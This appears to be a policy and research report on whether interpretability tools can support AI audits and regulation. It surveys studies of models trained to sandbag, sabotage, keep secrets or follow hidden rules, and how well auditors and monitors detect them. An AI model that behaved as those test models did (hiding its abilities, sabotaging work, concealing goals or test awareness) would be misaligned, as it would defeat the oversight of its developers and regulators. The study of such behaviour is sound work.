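Extra information can do harm because an agent has limited time and can spend it on false leads. One tool pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also sometimes failed to use good information. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent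 kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools, so comparing the autoencoder only with conversation would have overstated its value.

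*Pando* (2026) is a set of test models that follow hidden rules, such as a rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation and some give a misleading one. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. An apparent gain from a white-box method may therefore only mean that the investigators had not asked good enough questions. A fair trial has to compare each white-box method with an equally thorough effort to question the model.

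*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to keep a secret. White-box tools again beat a simple baseline but did worse than the best black-box methods. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. The paper reports that this method succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench tests, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead over the next-best method may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool.

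### Audits that include innocent models

The AuditBench agent was told that every model had a hidden behavior, but a lab examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one, so false alarms matter too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and that an audit catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the sound models. It will flag 9 flawed models and 99 sound ones, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being flawed. If the lab delayed every flagged release, most of the delayed models would be sound.

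*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to test for false alarms in detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were benign but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers. It judged one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models. Random guessing would have got 2.5 models right on average.

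Linear probes, the simple classifiers that had beaten sparse autoencoders, gave the blue team some of its best evidence, including a correct indication of deception in one sandbagging model. But they also raised false alarms, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust them. In a second round of 80 hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The blue team judged two of the five models correctly in that round. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers, and did not treat the promising results as evidence that the blue team could have won.

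Anthropic had more success when it tested its own pre-release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two benign ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. He judged all five models correctly, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

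This was a much easier test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, but the automated agent's summaries and average scores still exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to pick out among thousands of conversations in which the benign models also sometimes behaved badly. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. All the evidence in this audit came from what the models did and wrote, not from their activations.

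### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

The main objection to blind audits is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. A red team usually plants the flaw by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. This can leave an obvious trace in the model's activations, even when the conversation is unrelated to the flaw. For example, investigators can often discover a secret word by looking for a concept active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

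Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four internal tools still did much better on some versions than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the examples into the model's original training, as might happen with a natural flaw. No other training method made quirks consistently easier or harder to find across quirks, tools and models.

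Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected strange behaviour from ordinary conversations instead of planting flaws, and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case Gemma 3, an open model from Google, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when explaining a function that generates random numbers from two inputs named max and min. After the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had caused most of the errors.

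They then showed an AI model the original conversation and asked it whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an internal tool, either a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in trials with planted flaws. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt that doesn't stand out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but a natural-language autoencoder's output described the cause as leading to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

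This result is especially credible because Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles and his three co-authors had all worked on natural-language autoencoders. But the predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out activation patching and other interventions because these would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. The study therefore did not test whether circuits found by intervention would have helped.

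Defenders of blind audits can reply that nobody can score an investigator without knowing the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues could get that answer by editing a prompt, but labs most need tools that examine a model's internals when no such check exists. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team trains its models directly to underperform, whereas a model that sandbagged without such training might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

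Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the small models with harmless quirks. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they most resemble, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A correlation across 19 models cannot show that the damage caused the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that planted flaws always make internal tools look better than they are. A tool's score may depend as much on how the red team trained the model as on how good the tool is, so a lab should test its tools on flaws that several teams have planted in different ways.

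### Internal evidence before a release

AI companies publish a report called a system card with many new models, on how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include evidence from the models' internals. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the company used interpretability on questions that behaviour could not settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, or was thinking about how a grader would score its answer. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the tools. These claims are more careful than the advertisements for VIPER, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give the findings.

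Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic checked some findings from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural-language autoencoders suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers studied five such conversations, each with a different language, and found that the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. The faulty data is strong evidence because anyone with access to it can check it without trusting the autoencoder.

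Karvonen and colleagues doubted that the tool was necessary. They reported that in four published cases, including this one, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. The correct guess would also have been one of several possibilities, and the autoencoder may have saved the researchers time by pointing to the right one.

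The claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so is harder to check, because no document records what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed as expected. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned suspicion more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These results would be surprising if the descriptions were random, but the autoencoder might only be describing text that looks artificial, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from it. Its descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, it may name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm important findings by other methods.

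The clearest practical result of this work was the discovery of faulty training data, which helps engineers decide what to repair but not whether to release the model. None of these findings appears to have determined whether a model was released. When Anthropic argued in a risk report that its current models were unlikely to sabotage the company, it cited its pre-release audits. Treutlein and colleagues tested a reduced version of those audits, which worked without any internal evidence. These examples all come from one company, so they don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind use interpretability before a release.

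### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared the future of interpretability to a brain scan. He hoped labs would eventually be able to examine a model for a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power, then treat the problems and scan again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how labs release their most capable models. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself would bet strongly only on reaching reliable diagnosis within five to ten years.

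By December 2026 the published trials were well short of the goal. The best white-box tool on AuditBench succeeded in fewer than half of its runs, even with ten guesses, and the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help with natural behaviour. In November, Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods were good enough for the most serious failures, such as deception. These results may understate what a lab can do, because the AuditBench agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator would probably have made better use of the same tools.

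The goal is also hard to measure, because calculating the share of a model's problems that a method detects requires knowing how many there are, and some problems in a real model may be undiscovered. In a blind audit, the red team knows how many flaws it planted. Anthropic could restate its goal as finding a given share of planted flaws, with a limit on the false positive rate for benign models. It would still have to persuade people that the planted flaws resemble the ones they worry about.

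## What auditors and regulators ask of interpretability

Anthropic decided for itself how much internal evidence to collect before it released Claude Opus 4.6. By late 2026, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence both asked companies to let outsiders check their safety work. The European code gives outside evaluators access to a model's internals. The accord asks each company to find an outside auditor, but its clause on auditors does not specify what access they get.

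### What the European code allows

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced of these models, and the Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the code is obeying the law. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

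Signatories to the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what evaluators should have access to, including the model's activations, its logits, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list also includes gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each internal value. This access lets evaluators use internal evidence if they want to. The code excuses a company from outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Probably few people outside the labs can do interpretability work on a very large model, so companies may find it easy to claim that no evaluator was available.

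The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also sets a quality standard for evaluations. Results must be reproducible, free from serious errors of method, and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show that its method is sound in several ways, such as using large samples, keeping the people who label data from knowing which answer the company hopes for, or using written reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings". Showing that written reasoning matches the model's computation is an interpretability problem, and the code's definition gives no test for it. A company can avoid this problem by relying on the other methods.

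Many of the code's demands depend on best practice, which it defines as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. A test for explanations could work well and still not be best practice if the companies had not accepted it. The code also defines a higher standard, the state of the art, which signatories recognise they will often have to meet. But somebody still has to decide which interpretability methods are state of the art, and researchers disagreed about sparse autoencoders even after two years of experiments.

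That decision falls to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can ask a company to describe its evaluations in detail and explain why it chose a particular method. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the office had enough staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier research. An understaffed office would find it hard to reject an unconvincing explanation from a company that knows its own model far better than the office does.

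Interpretability may be more useful to regulators after something has gone wrong. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. The first report can leave out the cause, but the company must provide a root cause analysis no later than 60 days after resolving the incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. It need not describe a mechanism inside the model. Interpretability tools could still help a company find a cause that others can check, as they did when Anthropic traced its model's unexpected changes of language to badly translated training data. A company that had to establish the mechanism might well miss the deadline, since researchers took a couple of years to reconcile two accounts of how a toy network worked.

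### What the White House Accord leaves to companies

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

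The auditor has a narrow task under the clause quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Suppose a company builds a filter that is meant to catch 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If the auditor finds that it catches 60%, the filter is operating as intended and the audit is complete. The auditor does not have to say whether 60% is enough. Because the company wrote the specification as well as the program, a successful audit does not close the specification gap.

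The clauses on controls do not specify a method for monitoring alignment. A company could use linear probes on a model's activations or rely entirely on behavioural tests. If it used probes, the auditor would have to check that they worked, so the accord would create a demand for interpretability standards without mentioning interpretability. If it used only behavioural tests, the auditor would have no obvious reason to look inside the model.

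On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they promised to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by the same day. The wording of the December commitment is ambiguous. It could give the auditor a larger job than the accord does, since monitoring a model's safety would mean examining the model as well as the controls. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists monitoring as the internal team's job and hiring an auditor as a separate commitment.

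A company must therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. Stan also notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing. VIPER's makers began manufacturing chips before anyone had completed a proof, and the proof then had little influence on the product. Auditors could avoid this by helping to write the standards, but they would then be checking companies against rules that were partly their own.

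Each of the six companies sets its own minimum standards, so the standards may differ. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledge in the accord that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. A similar committee of companies wrote DO-333, aviation's rule on formal proof, but its members also included the regulators who would have to apply it. For now, an auditor's findings under the accord go to the directors of the company that hired the auditor.

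### Older rules in aviation and banking

Aviation and banking regulators, who had to consider automated decisions before chatbots existed, start with who needs an explanation and why. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which approves aircraft designs, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 to prepare manufacturers for later rules. The guidance separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need while using a system from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. The manufacturer has to identify these people, work out what each must know, and choose methods that provide it. The agency then judges the result as part of certification.

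Suppose a network finds the runway in a camera image. It could show the pilot the outline it found and a measure of its confidence, and the pilot could compare the outline with the view from the window. This would help the pilot decide whether to trust the system on that approach, but it wouldn't explain how the network found the runway. An investigator trying to learn why the network mistook a motorway for the runway would need much more information. The guidance allows a manufacturer to use evidence from inside the network for that purpose but does not prescribe a method. It also calls for evidence of how the manufacturer selected the data and trained and tested the network, much as older standards called for evidence of how a company wrote its code.

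In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who did not build the model and have enough standing to get it changed. Banks were to examine the theory and assumptions behind a model, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Government examiners could then review the banks' work.

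This guidance called on banks to look inside their models when they could. A bank that buys a model may not get to see the code, so the guidance suggested that it rely more on comparing the model with others and on varying the inputs to see how the output responds. A bank that uses a commercial language model is in much the same position. It can test the model thoroughly, but only the lab can patch its activations.

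Lending law comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. An American lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give the specific main reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. A lender can read the reasons directly off a simple scorecard that subtracts 40 points for missed payments and 10 for a short employment history. If it uses a neural network, it needs a method for working out how much each input contributed to the refusal, and different methods may give different reasons. The applicant cannot tell which reasons are right, so someone else has to check them.

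### Criticism that auditors can find

Lan and colleagues propose that auditors draw on criticism that researchers already produce but seldom publish. One of their examples concerns the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name, which had done well on the original faithfulness test. In a forum comment, a researcher reported that testing the circuit with causal scrubbing recovered only fractions of the original logit differences, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. An auditor who read only the published paper would not know about this result or whether anyone had later explained it.

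Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would attach such findings to the claims they affect. Anyone could post a failed replication, a partial result or an objection to a single graph. When several discussions led to the same lesson, someone could propose a guideline, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. An auditor choosing rules for a professional standard could then read the argument behind each rule. Aircraft manufacturers had no such record for DO-178B, which lists the evidence a company must produce but rarely explains why.

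The platform would also track what each claim depends on. Suppose a finding about a circuit assumes that a certain way of disabling attention heads does no other damage. If someone later showed that this assumption was wrong, the platform would mark the finding as doubtful and alert people who follow that finding. AI agents could trace long chains of such assumptions, with people checking their work. This would be especially useful in interpretability, where a fault in one popular method can undermine dozens of papers.

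Mathematicians did something similar when they restated and reused one another's proofs, but that work could help their careers. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking small parts of other people's papers brings researchers little prestige. They suggest public records of each person's reviews and replications, which could count in job applications. They have not yet shown that people would take part, and without regular contributors auditors would find few reviews or replications to consult.

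Their examples of successful standards come from other fields. In 2001 biologists published MIAME, a list of the minimum information that researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Doctors use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of medical evidence from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, but raters lower it if, for instance, the trials were small or their results conflicted.

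An auditor could use both kinds of rule. A reporting rule like MIAME would require researchers to state their prompts, their method of disabling components and any tests that failed. Lan and colleagues suggest, for example, that anyone who uses activation patching should try several sets of prompts and report how much the results vary. Lin and Liu similarly ask authors to list their causal assumptions. With a rating system like GRADE, a regulator would also learn how much to rely on a finding, but the raters would have to use their judgement.

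### Grading the methods

The scorecard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is based on the view that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of the paper's examples shows why this matters to auditors. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish uses the masculine form for the doctor, although the English sentence doesn't specify a gender. A researcher finds a neuron that controls this choice and wants to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men.

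Suppose that every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron is then equally likely to detect doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be unlawful bias, whereas detecting men is an ordinary part of translation. An auditor who tests only sentences like those in the training data could report either finding, because both would fit every result. Sentences about men in other jobs would show which finding is correct. A reproducible explanation, in the paper's sense, has to hold on such unfamiliar inputs as well as when someone repeats the original experiment.

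The paper gives these ratings:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to base its answer on concepts that experts have chosen and labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. If it gets a concept wrong, a doctor can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes, which makes the explanation easy to test. But experts must label new concepts for each task, and nobody built today's large language models this way. The rating for attention refers to explanations that only show which words a model attends to. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data. In one experiment, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in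 chat data, but it did not work on ordinary web text.

The ratings are a useful warning against accepting a method because it is popular, but an auditor could not apply them as they stand. The paper gives no rule for choosing between "maybe" and "yes", so another reader might fill in the table differently. It also has no row for circuits found by intervention, although it describes causal methods as more falsifiable than most. A rating for a family of methods is also weak evidence about any particular finding. Bricken and colleagues tested their feature for Arabic script in several ways, while other features from the same autoencoder were supported only by a plausible description.

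### Rituals and frozen methods

One objection to any such standard is that people will satisfy the checklist without serving its purpose. MIAME offers some evidence for this. In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat the analyses in 18 microarray papers from *Nature Genetics*, a journal that required authors to make their data public. They reproduced two fully and six in part, but failed with the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable. The rule had existed for years, but apparently nobody had checked that authors followed it. Without the rule, however, outsiders would have had less reason to expect the data and no standard for calling the papers deficient.

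Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as the final word, which is sensible advice for researchers but harder for an auditor to follow. A company pays for an opinion that its board or a regulator can act on, and a list of passed tests is easier to defend than a judgement, so the auditor will be tempted to treat the list as definitive, whatever its authors intended.

Another objection is that an early standard may preserve a bad method. Suppose that in mid-2024, soon after Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, regulators had required every safety audit to include a sparse autoencoder. Less than a year later, Google DeepMind found that simple probes detected harmful requests better. Companies would have had to keep using the weaker tool until regulators changed the rule. Aviation took 19 years to replace DO-178B, which was tolerable because methods for writing flight software changed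 slowly.

The European code's leading drafters asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Google DeepMind announced that it would work less on sparse autoencoders 17 months after Anthropic's first paper on them, so a two-year cycle could miss such a change. Lan and colleagues prefer guidelines that researchers can revise at any time. Such guidelines would keep up with the research, but a company needs to know before an audit which version it has to meet.

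A standard can avoid much of this by specifying the properties a method must have rather than a particular method. An auditor could demand that a tool find nothing in a random network, or that it outperform thorough questioning of the model. Both requirements would have exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders and would apply equally well to whatever replaces them.

Some researchers doubt that explanations need standards if they produce practical results. If adjusting a feature makes a model behave better, they see no need to ask whether the description of the feature is right. Lan and colleagues reply that someone must still define "better", and that a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter in use. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to skip evaluation altogether, but it also implies that auditors could often test the result directly without checking the explanation, unless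 they fear behaviour that a test would not reveal.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor who wants to test an explanation needs to change a model's internal values as well as read them. The European code's list of access includes activations and gradients, but read-only access would not let an auditor patch activations. Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing a model's weights, since anyone who copied them could run the model without safeguards. They could instead run an auditor's experiments on their own computers, but the auditor would then need some assurance that the experiments used the version the company means to release. In practice, outside evaluators have usually had limited access, little technical information and little time.

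The auditor would also need a procedure fixed in enough detail that a second auditor would get the same answer. The European code's definition of reproducibility covers the data, code and conditions of a test. For interpretability, it would also have to cover choices such as how to disable a component, since equally acceptable choices often led to different statements in Mahale's study. Fixing these choices would make auditors agree, but they could all be wrong in the same way. A cautious standard would require auditors to use several procedures and report any disagreement between the results.

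Known error rates are further away. The natural way to measure them is a blind audit, but a convincing measurement takes more planted flaws than researchers have usually had. Suppose a method really misses 5% of flaws. The chance that it finds n flaws in a row is

0.95ⁿ,

which first falls below 5% when n is 59. An auditor would therefore have to find 59 different flaws without a miss to be reasonably confident that the method misses fewer than one in twenty. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Even a perfect score on all 14 would be compatible with a method that misses 19% of such behaviours. The auditor would need a similar number of sound models to measure false alarms. And these figures assume that planted flaws resemble real ones, which researchers have good reason to doubt.

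Under the European code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. This independence is harder to arrange than to define. A large accounting firm could lose an AI lab as a client with little effect on its income. A small group of interpretability specialists might get most of its income from two or three labs, and would risk losing some of it each time it reported something unwelcome. The firms most financially able to stay independent may therefore be those that know least about neural networks.

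Several of those firms quickly commented on the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in it, and the *Fortune* article discloses that Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance of the kind discussed. In the Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor asks for rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, present the accounting firm EY's advice to directors. These people know how audits go wrong, and their request for rules seems reasonable. But they would also benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. Their experience is mostly in checking whether an organisation follows its procedures, which an auditor can do very well without being able to tell whether a probe detects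 deception.

The researchers have interests as well. Six of the seven people who wrote the proposal for auditable interpretability list an affiliation with Martian, an AI company that would probably gain if customers wanted certified explanations. Fazl Barez, one of the six, also co-wrote the paper that grades the four families of methods and led the November survey of the field, so the demand for standards comes from fewer people than the number of papers suggests. These interests are not a reason to dismiss the demand, since Airbus and the makers of verification tools also stood to gain from aviation's rule on proof, which they helped to write. However, they could point to aircraft on which proofs had already replaced tests, while nobody can yet point to a release decision that an independent auditor based on a model's internals.
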